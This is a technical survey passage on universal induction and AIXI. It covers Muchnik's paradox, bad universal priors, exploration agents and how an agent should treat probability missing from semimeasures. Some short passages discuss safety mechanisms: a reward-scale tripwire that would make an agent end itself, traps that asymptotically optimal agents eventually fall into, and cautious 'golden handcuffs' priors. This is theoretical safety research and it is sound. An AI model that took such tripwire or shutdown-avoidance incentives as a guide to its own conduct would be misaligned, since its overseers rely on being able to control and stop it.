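The paradox doesn't arise for computable betting without a minimum stake. We can split any such strategy between two gamblers. One copies its proportions on odd days and sits out the even days, and the other does the reverse. If the original strategy multiplies its capital by 1.5 on the first day and by 1.2 on the second, its gain is 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, the product of the two gamblers' gains. If the product grows without limit, at least one of the gains must too. But a lower semicomputable strategy keeps raising its stakes on both outcomes, so the gamblers never know which proportions to copy.

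The construction in *Aspects of Muchnik's paradox in restricted betting* (Barmpalias and Liu, 2022) centres on a short argument. Let F be the capital of the best gambler on first bits of pairs and S the capital of the best gambler on second bits, scaled so that F + S ≤ 1. We look for a next pair of bits that keeps F + S at most 1. We first list 00 and 10 as candidates. If F + S eventually exceeds 1 on both, we add a third candidate, which is 01 if F(0) ≤ F(1) at that moment and 11 otherwise.

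One of the candidates always works. In the case F(0) ≤ F(1), we have F(1) + S(00) ≥ F(0) + S(00) > 1. At fair odds, F(0) + F(1) ≤ 2F and S(00) + S(01) ≤ 2S. Therefore

F(0) + S(01) ≤ 2F + 2S − (F(1) + S(00)) < 2 − 1 = 1.

Later increases in F(1) or S(00) only lower this bound. The same calculation works for 11 in the other case.

At most three of the four possible pairs ever become candidates. A gambler who may bet on all bits can put a third of the capital on each, and fair odds pay four times the stake on a correct pair, so each pair multiplies the capital by 4/3. After 24 pairs, this gambler has about 1,000 times the starting capital, while the two restricted gamblers never get rich.

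A gambler's capital on fair coin tosses is a semimeasure divided by the probabilities of the tosses the gambler bets on. After t rounds, ζ and ξ are therefore each at most a constant times 2^−t on this sequence, while M is at least a constant times (4/3)^t · 2^−2t. The gap between M and ζ·ξ is the same as in Bauwens's first construction, so the excess is again about 0.207 bits per symbol. *Additivity of on-line decision complexity is violated by a linear term* (Bauwens, 2009) says that Muchnik's own proof implies only a logarithmic excess.

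The sequence is fairly predictable, since about 0.79·N bits are enough to describe its first N symbols. Barmpalias and Liu also show that the paradox can't occur if, for some fixed c < 1/2, the complexity of the first N symbols is below c·N for infinitely many N. For each string σ with such a short description, a gambler can set aside a capital of 2^−|σ|/2, where |σ| is the length of σ, and double it at each of the |σ|/2 even positions. The gambler then collects a capital of 1 for infinitely many beginnings of the sequence. It is open whether the paradox can occur when the complexity is between N/2 and 0.79·N.

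### Additivity with bounded memory

If uncomputability causes the excess, it should disappear when we consider only programs that can use a limited amount of memory. Let C^s be the length of the shortest program that prints a string using at most s cells of memory. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* proves that the dialogue complexity of a string of N bits, with a memory limit of s + 6N + O(1), is at most

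C^s + O(log s + log N).

For a string of 1,000 bits and a limit of a million cells, the two sides of the dialogue need only about 6,000 more cells. The logarithms of the cell limit and the string length are about 20 and 10 bits, not counting the unknown constant.

The proof works because C^s is computable. A program with s cells of memory has only finitely many states, so it either stops or repeats a state and runs forever. We can therefore list all strings of length N for which C^s is below a given k. Let Q(y) be the number of listed strings that begin with y, divided by 2^k. We can compute Q exactly, so it splits into an action part and a percept part just as any computable semimeasure does. A memory-bounded version of the coding theorem then turns both parts into interactive programs.

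The log s term is necessary because without it, we could let s grow without limit and contradict the 2013 theorem. The shortest programs may need so much memory that log s is larger than the excess itself.

A similar theorem for time limits cannot be proved if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Bauwens gives the example of two large primes and their product, which are much easier to produce in that order than in reverse. The order of a dialogue can therefore matter even for computable quantities when time is limited.

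Barmpalias and Liu prove that Muchnik's paradox also returns for computable strategies if they may bet only whole amounts. A gambler who bets on every other bit loses at least 1 with each wrong bet, so an adversary can choose those bits to make the gambler stop betting. A gambler who always bets 1 on the outcome 1 can win back those losses on the remaining bits. Splitting a strategy in two requires scaling its bets, which the restriction to whole amounts prevents. Probabilities have no smallest unit, so this obstacle doesn't affect priors.

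### The consequence for ξ and env(M)

Bauwens's theorem bears on Wyeth and Hutter's conjecture that ξ does not dominate env(M), though the following inference appears in neither paper. M is a constant times pol(M)·env(M), and along Bauwens's history it exceeds ζ·ξ by a factor that grows at least like (4/3)^t. The product of pol(M)/ζ and env(M)/ξ is therefore unbounded, so at least one of the ratios is unbounded. This means that ζ does not dominate pol(M), or ξ does not dominate env(M), or both.

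It also follows that pol(M) and env(M) can't both be lower semicomputable, because ζ and ξ would then dominate them. The theorem doesn't show which of them is not lower semicomputable, and the conjecture is only about the percept side.

If actions and percepts are both single bits, we can put a fixed bit in front of every history and define M′(x) = M(0x). M′ is also a universal prior, because M dominates every semimeasure that first prints 0 and then continues like a given ν. The extra bit shifts all positions by one, so M′ predicts each action as M would predict a bit in a percept position, and vice versa.

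If ξ does not dominate env(M′), the conjecture holds for M′. Otherwise, by the theorem applied to M′, ζ does not dominate pol(M′). As a function of x, ξ(0x) is a lower semicomputable policy, so ζ dominates it. Since pol(M′)(x) equals env(M)(0x), the ratio of env(M) to ξ is unbounded on histories of the form 0x, so the conjecture holds for M.

The conjecture is therefore true for at least one of any such pair of universal priors. It may fail for others, because two universal priors can agree up to a constant factor but make different one-step predictions.

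By the same argument, after t rounds at least one of the two ratios is as large as a constant times (4/3)^(t/2). The advantage of env(M) over ξ therefore reaches about 0.2·t bits for infinitely many t on suitable histories.

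## What dominance leaves open for an agent that must choose

Dominance makes ξ's predictions accurate on the history the agent produces. That is enough for prediction, but an agent must compare its possible actions, including those it never takes. Hutter saw this difficulty in 2000 but still expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", meaning that no other program could learn significantly faster. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter published the main case against this claim in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

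### Untried actions

Suppose the agent is in one of two environments, B with prior weight 0.75 or G with prior weight 0.25. Action 0 earns a reward of 0.5 in both. Action 1 earns 0 in B and 1 in G. If the agent only takes action 0, it predicts every percept perfectly, but both environments produce the same percepts, so the odds of B to G stay at 3:1 and the agent never learns which environment it is in.

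Whether the agent tries action 1 depends on how much weight it gives to future rewards. If each round's reward counts γ times as much as the previous round's, and the total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then always taking action 0 is worth 0.5. Trying action 1 once and then keeping the better action is worth 1 in G and 0.5γ in B, which gives an expected value of 0.25 + 0.375γ. This exceeds 0.5 if γ is above 2/3. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore tries action 1 immediately. An agent with γ = 0.5 never tries it, so in G it earns half of what it could.

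If B instead gives reward 0 in every round after the agent first takes action 1, then trying action 1 is worth only 0.25 for every γ, so even a very patient agent never tries it.

Hutter's convergence theorem covers only the actions taken, so he added the condition that the environment be *uniform*, meaning that the prediction errors for all other actions are at most a constant times the error for the action taken. AIXI can learn to act well in uniform environments if it plans a bounded number of rounds ahead, but he conceded that some relevant environments are not uniform. G is not uniform because the error for action 0 is zero, while the agent assigns a probability of 0.25 to reward 1 after action 1 when the true probability is 1.

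### Heaven, hell and one correct action among N

For sequences, the complexity K(μ) alone limits the number of mistakes. Suppose we always guess the bit that has the higher probability under M. Whenever we guess wrong, the correct bit had probability at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to M's loss. If a sequence has a 20-bit program, M's total loss is at most about 20 bits, so we make at most about 20 wrong guesses.

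A similar bound holds for random sequences. If some other predictor makes E errors on average, guessing with M leads to at most

H + √(4EH + H²)

more, where H is about ln 2 · K(μ). For K(μ) = 20 and E = 1,000, this is about 250 additional errors. As the sequence gets longer, the additional errors per round shrink to zero.

Hutter gives two examples to show that no such bound holds for agents. In one, the first action determines all the rewards. One environment gives reward 1 forever after action 0 (*heaven*) and reward 0 forever after action 1 (*hell*), and the other environment does the reverse. Both have very short descriptions. Yet any policy that starts with a fixed action loses all T rewards of the first T rounds in one of them, and a policy that chooses its first action by a coin toss loses T/2 on average in each. An agent in hell soon predicts its percepts almost perfectly but can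 no longer earn any reward.

In the other example, one of N possible actions always earns 1 and the rest always earn 0. The correct action may come last in whatever order a policy tries them, after N − 1 failures. Most of the N actions have no description much shorter than log2 N bits, so the number of failures can be about 2^K(μ). With N = 2^20, the agent can take more than a million wrong actions in a 20-bit environment.

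Each of these failures adds very little to the agent's prediction loss. If the agent gives each action an equal chance of being the correct one, it predicts reward 0 for its first attempt with probability 1 − 1/N, so a failure adds about 1.4 millionths of a bit. Over all N − 1 failures, the loss adds up to exactly log2 N = 20 bits. A wrong action can therefore use almost none of the 20 bits, whereas a wrong guess about a binary sequence uses at least one.

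Hutter didn't count these examples against AIXI, because no other policy does better in them. He proposed counting wrong decisions instead of lost rewards, so that ending up in hell counts as one mistake. Under his definition, an agent is asymptotically optimal if the fraction of its decisions that are wrong shrinks to zero. He also noted that a bound of 2^K(μ) is less serious if the early percepts reveal most of μ, for instance by including the correct action. The relevant complexity is then that of μ given the history, which may be a few bits. But Hutter reported in 2009 that the posterior weights don't follow this conditional complexity when the prior weights are 2^−K(ν), so the argument still needs to be fixed.

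### The dogmatic prior

The defence that no policy could do better fails for a prior that Leike and Hutter construct. Take any computable policy π and let ν_π be the following environment. As long as the agent follows π, it returns percepts with the probabilities of ξ. At the first departure from π, it switches to reward 0 and stays there. Because π is computable, a program can check whether the agent has followed it, so ν_π is lower semicomputable and belongs to ξ's class. The *dogmatic prior* for a small number ε > 0 is

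ξ′ = ½·ν_π + (ε/2)·ξ.

The mixture ξ′ is still universal. For every environment ν in the class, ξ′ ≥ (ε/2)·ξ ≥ (ε/2)·2^−K(ν)·ν, so ξ′ dominates everything that ξ dominates. With ε = 0.01, the dominance constant is 200 times smaller than it is for ξ, a difference of fewer than eight bits. The bound on the total squared prediction error rises by only about 2.6.

The same constant can permanently determine the behaviour of an agent that plans with ξ′. While the agent follows π, ν_π and ξ assign the same probabilities to every percept, so their posterior weights remain at 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 99% and 1%. Departing from π earns 0 under ν_π and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most about 0.0099. If the agent expects to earn more than 0.01 by continuing with π, it continues, even if another action would earn the maximum reward under ξ.

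A positive reward after a single departure from π would refute ν_π. In sequence prediction, the next symbol arrives whatever the predictor believes, and a hypothesis that ruled it out loses its weight. Here the agent can receive the refuting percept only by departing from π, which it doesn't do because it believes in ν_π.

Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. Suppose π predicts every third bit correctly and the others incorrectly. If ε is small enough, AIXI follows π and gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would by tossing a coin. When AIXI chooses between slot machines, a dogmatic prior can also keep it on any machine that pays something on average.

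The threat stops working if the agent cares only about the current reward. Such an agent soon comes to expect almost no reward from following π in a round where π is about to predict incorrectly, so it has nothing to lose by departing from π. When it departs, it discovers that the threat is not carried out.

If AIXI has a fixed lifetime of m rounds, then for every deterministic policy there is a universal mixture under which only that policy is optimal, because a finite table of actions is always computable. Leike and Hutter also describe an *indifference prior*, under which all policies are equally good. Its universal machine reads m random bits at the start of each program and flips the agent's action in round t if bit t is 1. The resulting action is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the agent chose, so the first m percepts have the same probabilities for all actions. However, this makes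 each program m bits longer, so a lifetime of 1,000 rounds requires a far more peculiar machine than the dogmatic prior does.

A third construction, in Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the prior unchanged. It concerns AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, which uses only programs that provably never overstate their expected reward. The construction modifies the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, and the machine computes what it did before. But by Gödel's theorem, arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so AIXItl finds no acceptable program.

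### Pareto optimality and intelligence scores

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, counts Pareto optimality among the strongest known results for a completely general agent.

Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that always takes action 0. Suppose a policy π̃ did at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Take a history after which the two policies choose different actions, and construct an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever after π's action and reward 0 forever after any other. This environment is computable even if π isn't, because its program only has to store a finite history and one action. But π̃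 does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption.

Another way to compare agents is to average their performance. The *Legg–Hutter intelligence* of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ w_ν · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of π in environment ν, between 0 and 1, and w_ν is the weight of ν in ξ. This sum equals the expected reward of π under ξ. AIXI maximizes that reward by definition, so it has the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this property as the basis for a formal definition of machine intelligence, and names the uncomputability of AIXI and of the score as the main difficulty.

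The result requires the agent and the score to use the same prior. Some computable policies score arbitrarily close to the minimum under the original ξ, and a dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any one of them. We can also keep the agent and change the prior used for scoring. If AIXI's first action is a1, we give a weight of 0.99 to an environment in which a1 leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", some universal mixture gives it nearly the highest possible score.

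Hutter wrote in 2009 that one could regard AIXI as optimal by construction, which he called an "easy way out". This position is consistent, but it means that AIXI's high score is not evidence that ξ was a good choice of prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

### Natural reference machines

One could reply that a dogmatic prior comes from an absurd universal machine, and that a natural machine would not cause this problem. In 2009, Hutter expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the machine but had no proof. He listed formally identifying natural machines as the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. Markus Müller had tried to solve it by letting universal machines simulate each other at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

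An obvious requirement for a natural machine is that it and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. This excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but it doesn't exclude a dogmatic prior with a simple policy π. The dogmatic machine can imitate the standard one with about −log2 ε additional bits, or ten bits for ε = 0.001. For the standard machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program only has to describe π, ε and the standard machine. We would also have to choose the standard machine first, which is the original problem.

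*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" machine, an obvious common choice. People could still write programs in their own languages and supply the interpreters as background information. This is meant to keep the hidden constants in the bounds small, which is sensible for prediction. For an agent, even a ten-bit constant can be too large, so the agreed machine would have to be free of particular biases as well as close to other machines.

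Even a perfectly natural machine would not solve a problem that Laurent Orseau found in 2010. In Leike's version of the proof, action β earns 1/2 in every round, and action α starts an expedition of many rounds that earn nothing. Later expeditions last longer, and eventually each takes up almost all of the future that matters to the agent. If AIXI went on infinitely many expeditions, it would learn to expect almost no reward when starting one. But this environment is deterministic and has prior weight w, so its posterior weight never falls below w, and always taking β is worth at least w/2. AIXI therefore stops exploring after some round t0.

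Another environment is identical up to t0, but in it α earns 1 in every later round. AIXI receives the same percepts as before, keeps taking β and falls 1/2 short of the optimum in each of those rounds. Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*, and it occurs under every universal prior. Choosing a better machine may prevent absurd behaviour, but it can't make AIXI learn to act optimally in all computable environments.

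If some sequence of policies approaches optimal behaviour in every environment of a class, on the histories that the Bayesian agent itself produces, then the Bayesian agent does too. Hutter applied this theorem to finite environments in which the agent can always get back to every state, provided that the agent plans further and further ahead and its prior contains only such environments. The class behind ξ includes heaven and hell, so the theorem doesn't apply to AIXI.

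### Adding exploration

One response to the good enough effect is to make the agent explore more than it considers worthwhile. Leike points out that occasional single actions are not enough, because an agent may have to take an unfamiliar action for many rounds before it benefits. It must therefore explore infinitely often, each time for a whole *effective horizon*, the number of rounds that carry nearly all of the future's discounted weight. If γ = 0.9, the next 44 rounds carry 99% of that weight.

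Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp decides when to explore by calculating how much information about the environment it expects to gain. If the amount exceeds a threshold, it explores for an effective horizon. Otherwise, it acts like AIXI for one round. The threshold gradually falls to zero. The agent Inq, from *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019), is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn.

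Thompson sampling needs no such calculation. The agent draws an environment at random, acts as if it were the true one for an effective horizon, and then draws again. In the example with B and G, it draws G with probability 0.25 each time, so after about four draws on average it tries action 1 and learns which environment it is in. More generally, if the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and that environment's weight falls. An environment that predicts too little reward may not be refuted for a while, but the true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent continues to draw it from time to time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad universal priors.

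The three agents have different guarantees about their shortfall from optimal behaviour.

| Agent | What tends to zero | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | The shortfall averaged over all rounds so far | The horizon grows more slowly than the number of rounds |
| Thompson sampling | The expected shortfall in each round | None on the discounting |
| Inq | The shortfall itself, with probability 1 | The horizon stays bounded |

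These guarantees hold for every universal prior, so exploration removes the permanent effect of a dogmatic prior, though this may take a very long time. If the environments whose optimal policy departs from π have a total weight of one in a million, Thompson sampling needs about a million draws before it first leaves π. The guarantees are only asymptotic, so an agent can satisfy all of them even if it wastes its first billion rounds.

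Randomness is necessary for Inq's guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy has a shortfall that tends to zero in every computable environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds that, by the same theorem, deterministic policies, including AIXI, can't even keep the shortfall below ε in the long run if ε is less than 1/4. The paper's agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward that will follow each action, without modelling the percepts in between. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a fixed probability it picks one at random. Since it never stops exploring, it aims only for a shortfall below ε.

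Exploration can also lose a lot of expected reward under the prior. In an example from Leike's thesis, one slot machine always pays 1 − ε, one of n others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 rounds, a Bayesian agent stays with the safe machine and loses 1 in total compared with the best choice. Thompson sampling searches for the best machine and loses about 500.

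### Regret and recoverable environments

The *regret* of a policy after T rounds is how far its expected total reward falls below the highest that any policy could have obtained. Regret is *sublinear* if regret divided by T tends to zero as T grows. Every policy fails to achieve sublinear regret in at least one of the heaven-and-hell environments, so guaranteeing it requires an assumption about the environment.

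Leike assumes that the environment is *recoverable*. This means that however badly an agent behaves before round t, if it then switches to the optimal policy, the value it can expect from that point approaches, as t increases, what it could expect had it behaved optimally all along. Under this assumption, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret if the horizon grows more slowly than the number of rounds and the discount weights are positive and decreasing.

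Whether this assumption holds depends on the discounting as well as the environment. Suppose that recovering from a mistake always takes ten rounds without reward. With γ = 0.9, those ten rounds contain 65% of the future's value, no matter how late the mistake occurs, so the environment isn't recoverable. Leike suggests giving round t the weight e^(−√t)/√t instead, which makes the agent look further ahead as it gets older. The ten rounds then contain about 5% of the future's value in round 10,000 and 0.5% in round 1,000,000, so the environment becomes recoverable.

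*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) notes that without recoverability, regret can grow linearly even for an agent that knows the environment and acts optimally under its own discounting. With γ = 0.5, for example, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards has a discounted value of 0.5, while a reward of 0.4 in every round has a value of only 0.4. The agent therefore takes the 1, and its regret grows by about 0.4 per round from then on.

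Recoverability excludes the traps that make exploration dangerous. If traps exist, an agent that must eventually act optimally in every computable environment has to test them, because any of them might hide a large reward. Thompson sampling therefore eventually ignores the threat of hell in a dogmatic prior, even when the threat is real. Once the agent is in hell, its shortfall is zero because all actions there are equally good. Leike therefore warns that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal.

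*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a more general version for agents with the same kind of guarantee as Inq, assuming the environment never offers nearly maximal rewards forever. Such an agent tries everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible to it.

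## What the missing probability means

The probability missing from an environment's next prediction can depend on the agent's action. Martin and colleagues define the semimeasure loss after history h and action a_t as

L_ν(h a_t) = 1 − Σ ν(e_t | h a_t),

where the sum runs over all possible percepts e_t. A pure predictor can often ignore this quantity. An agent can't, because it must decide whether a large loss counts against an action.

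Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the environment returns no percept, then or later. The loss is therefore 0 after action 1 and 1/2 after action 2. Rewards in round t have the weight 2^−t, and these weights add up to 1, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives the reward of round t with probability 2^−t, so its expected total is

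2 · (1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + 1/8 · 1/8 + …) = 2/3.

Both actions have an expected immediate reward of 1, but action 2 also halves the chance of every later reward. So if rounds that never happen are worth nothing, the agent should take action 1.

### Iterative and recursive value

The figure of 2/3 comes from the *recursive* value function, which adds up the expected reward of each round:

W = Σt Σ γ_t · r_t · ν(e1:t ‖ a1:t).

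The inner sum runs over all percept sequences of length t, and the policy supplies the actions. r_t is the reward in round t, and γ_t is its weight, here 2^−t. The name refers to an equivalent formula that computes a history's value from the next reward and the value of the longer history.

Hutter originally used the *iterative* value function. It fixes a last round m, adds up the total rewards of all histories that reach round m, and then lets m grow:

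V = lim Σ (γ_1·r_1 + … + γ_m·r_m) · ν(e1:m ‖ a1:m).

The two definitions agree if the environment loses no probability. If a history ends, V omits all of that history's rewards, including those the agent has already received. An agent that always takes action 2 reaches round m with probability 2^−m, and its total reward is never more than 2, so V is 0.

In this example, action 1 has the higher value under both definitions. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives one where they rank the actions differently. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε and then 0 forever. With the weights 2^−t and ε = 0.01, the recursive value is 0.5 for α and 0.005 for β. The iterative value of α is 0, so an agent that maximizes V takes β and gives up 99% of the reward it could have had.

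Leike and Hutter describe V as conditioning on surviving forever. This is slightly misleading, because the formula doesn't divide by the probability of survival. They decline to discuss whether an environment can really end, and prefer W because it is easier to approximate. If rewards are never negative, each further round can only increase the partial sum for W, so every partial sum is a lower bound on W. The sums for V can rise or fall as m grows, because more histories have ended by then.

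### Termination

The missing probability can be read most literally as the probability that the interaction ends. This reading matches how programs produce semimeasures and is easy to simulate. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes how to sample strings from a semimeasure by adding each symbol with the probability the semimeasure gives it and stopping with the remaining probability. Among 1,000 histories sampled this way for an agent that always takes action 2, about 500 end without a reward, 250 after one reward and 125 after two.

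Martin and colleagues call such an ending the agent's death. A policy chooses an action only after a percept, so an agent that receives no percept never acts again. They compare this with a second definition, in which death is a state that the agent can't leave. For any environment μ, they construct an environment μ′ by adding one percept with reward 0. After each action, μ′ returns this percept with probability L_μ(h a_t), and once it appears, it repeats forever. All other percepts keep their probabilities.

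The environment μ′ loses no probability, and every policy has the same recursive value in μ′ as in μ. The proof splits the sum for μ′ into histories with and without the additional percept. Histories without it contribute what they did before, and histories with it add only zeros after it appears. An agent that maximizes W therefore behaves as if it received a reward of 0 in every round after death, though nobody specified this reward.

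Because of the missing probability, an agent's behaviour can depend on where the reward scale starts. In an environment that loses no probability, adding the same number to every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. In the example, however, subtracting 3 turns the rewards 1 and 2 into −2 and −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the ranking reverses. Subtracting 0.6 also reverses it, even though both rewards remain positive, because the values become 0.4 and about 0.47.

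Suppose we add a third action that certainly ends the interaction. Its value is 0 on either scale, so it is the worst of the three actions with the original rewards and the best after we subtract 3. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for an agent that knows its environment, assuming that at least one action has a nonzero value. If no reward is negative, the agent never takes an action that certainly ends the interaction. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. They suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of it, but they concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

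Sterkenburg objects to reading the loss as something like the end of the universe. Sequence prediction is supposed to be general because we can encode any possibility in the sequence, and that should include this one. The environment μ′ does encode it, but because μ′ loses no probability, it is lower semicomputable only if it is computable. We can therefore encode the ending in any single environment, but not throughout ξ's class without losing approximation from below.

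### What an agent learns by surviving

An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the probability of death, but it only ever observes its own survival. Let μ_norm be the environment obtained by rescaling μ's one-step probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, μ_norm always gives reward 2 after action 2. Each time the agent survives a round, the odds of μ against μ_norm are multiplied by 1 − L_μ(h a_t), so they never rise while the agent is alive. Only its death would raise them, and the agent can't learn from that.

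Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for μ and 0.3 for μ_norm. Always taking action 2 is then worth 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 2, or about 1.07, more than the value of always taking action 1. The agent initially puts the probability of dying from action 2 at 0.35. If it survives ten rounds of action 2, the odds of μ against μ_norm fall by a factor of 1,024, and its estimate of the probability of dying from the next action 2 falls to about 0.001. This happens even if μ is the true environment and the agent was lucky to survive.

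Martin and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, AIXI's estimate of the loss converges to 0 along its own history for any computable environment μ, whether or not μ loses probability. But if the agent keeps taking action 2 in μ, it survives forever with probability 0, so the theorem concerns no history that actually occurs. The theorem is more informative if the danger shrinks over time. With a loss of 2^−t in round t, for instance, the agent has about a 29% chance of surviving forever.

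The agent learns nothing about dangers it avoids. If it starts with a probability of 0.9 for μ, always taking action 2 is worth only 0.8, and trying it once before returning to action 1 is worth 0.825. The agent therefore always takes action 1. μ and μ_norm agree on that action, so the agent's probability for μ stays at 0.9, and it continues to believe that action 2 would kill it with probability 0.45. Martin and colleagues describe the same effect with an agent that never jumps off a cliff and becomes certain that it will live forever, but not that it would survive the jump.

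### Ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to coincide with a chance of death. A hypothesis can stop making predictions while the world goes on. For example, Wood and colleagues' lower bound on the fraction lost after n rounds is c·2^−K(n). This bound is unusually high at n = 2^20 because that number has a short description, whether or not anything dangerous happens then. Conversely, an environment can represent the destruction of the agent's body as a blank percept repeated forever, without losing any probability.

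They instead treat the missing probability as unknown. When the evidence doesn't determine a single probability measure, *imprecise probability* theory represents a belief by a set of them, called a *credal set*. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the approach to work by Levi and Walley. A semimeasure naturally determines a credal set.

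Combining the environment with a policy gives a semimeasure ν on histories, and we assume that ν(ε) = 1. The loss at a finite history is the probability that the history stops there. For any event A (a set of infinite histories), let ν(A) be the probability that the history continues forever and belongs to A, plus the probability that it stops at a point from which every continuation belongs to A. A has at least this probability however we fill in the missing part. The *core* of ν is the set of all probability measures p on infinite histories with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

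For example, suppose a semimeasure loses half its probability at the empty string and gives 1/4 each to the strings 0 and 1. The measures in its core can divide the lost half between 0 and 1 in any way, so the probability they assign to 0 as the first symbol ranges from 1/4 to 3/4.

To obtain a single value from a semimeasure, Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

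∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

For each threshold b, ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is certain to reach b. For an ordinary probability measure, the integral equals the expected utility. If u can be negative, a second term subtracts 1 − ν(u ≥ b) for thresholds below 0.

We can now compute the value of always taking action 2, with the total weighted reward as the utility. Suppose first that a reward of 0 is also possible in principle. One reward of 2 guarantees a total of 1, two guarantee 1.5, and three guarantee 1.75. The agent receives at least this many rewards with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The integral is therefore

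1 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/4 + 1/4 · 1/8 + … = 2/3,

the same as the recursive value. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this holds whenever there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and one of them is 0.

The Choquet integral is pessimistic. A theorem by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler shows that for a bounded utility it equals the lowest expected utility among all measures in the core. The measure that gives this minimum assigns the missing probability at each point to the worst continuation. If the lowest reward is 0, the worst continuation gives reward 0 forever, so the agent's total is what it has already received. The recursive value function gives the same total, for a different reason.

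In Wyeth and Hutter's example, however, the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Even the worst continuation then pays 1 in every round. A total of 1 is certain from the start, and it rises to 1.5 after one reward of 2 and to 1.75 after two. The integral becomes

1 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/4 + … = 4/3.

Always taking action 2 is now better than always taking action 1, because an agent that is merely ignorant still expects reward, while a dead agent receives none. Pessimism isn't responsible for this, since every other measure in the core gives action 2 a value of at least 4/3.

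More generally, if every round after the loss pays a default reward d, always taking action 2 is worth (2 + 2d)/3, which exceeds 1 when d is above 1/2. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use such a default to make an agent cautious. The actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a run of high rewards, the agent therefore avoids unfamiliar plans that might lead to −L. They set undefined rewards to 0, but expect their results to hold for any default between −L and 1. They also describe a version, a case of the Choquet integral, in which only undefined rewards get the value −L. In the example above, a default of −10 would lower the value of always taking action 2 to −6.

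### Negative rewards and computability

Under the ignorance reading, the ranking of policies does not depend on where the reward scale starts. If we subtract 3 from every possible reward, the Choquet value of every policy falls by 3. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2 and always taking action 2 is worth −5/3, so their order is unchanged. The third action, which certainly stops the percepts, is worth −2, because the worst continuation gives a reward of −2 in every round. An agent that uses the Choquet integral never values an end to the percepts above the worst possible future, so it has no reason to seek one.

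This also means the integral can't express some preferences that make sense under the termination reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value equals an ordinary expected utility in which every history that stops has the lowest utility of any of its infinite continuations. If we take termination literally, we can assign any utility to a history that stops. With negative rewards, for example, an agent may prefer an early end to every possible continuation, but the Choquet integral can't value an early end above the worst continuation.

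In return, the Choquet value is easier to approximate. A history's guaranteed utility is the lowest utility among its infinite continuations. The Choquet value is the guaranteed utility at the start plus a sum over all longer histories, in which each history contributes its probability under ν times the increase in guaranteed utility during its last round. These increases are never negative, because each percept only removes possible continuations. Better approximations of ν from below therefore give better approximations of the value from below.

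Under the termination reading, a negative reward lowers the utility of a history, so raising our estimate of the history's probability lowers our estimate of the value. If all rewards are negative or 0, we can approximate the value from above, but typically not from below.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet value is lower semicomputable if the semimeasure is lower semicomputable and the utility is lower semicomputable, nonnegative and *continuous*. Continuity means that the possible utilities of a history's continuations narrow to a single value as the history gets longer. The highest Choquet value that any policy can achieve in a lower semicomputable environment is lower semicomputable too, because a program can approximate the values of all deterministic policies in parallel and track the largest.

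Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking action 1 in round t, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Waiting another round is then always better, but never taking the action gives no reward.

The gain in computability has limited consequences for AIXI. Its nearly optimal versions are limit computable even without values that we can approximate from below. Updating on a history also requires division, after which we often can't approximate the values from below. But the agent can compare actions after a given history without dividing, because they all share the same divisor.

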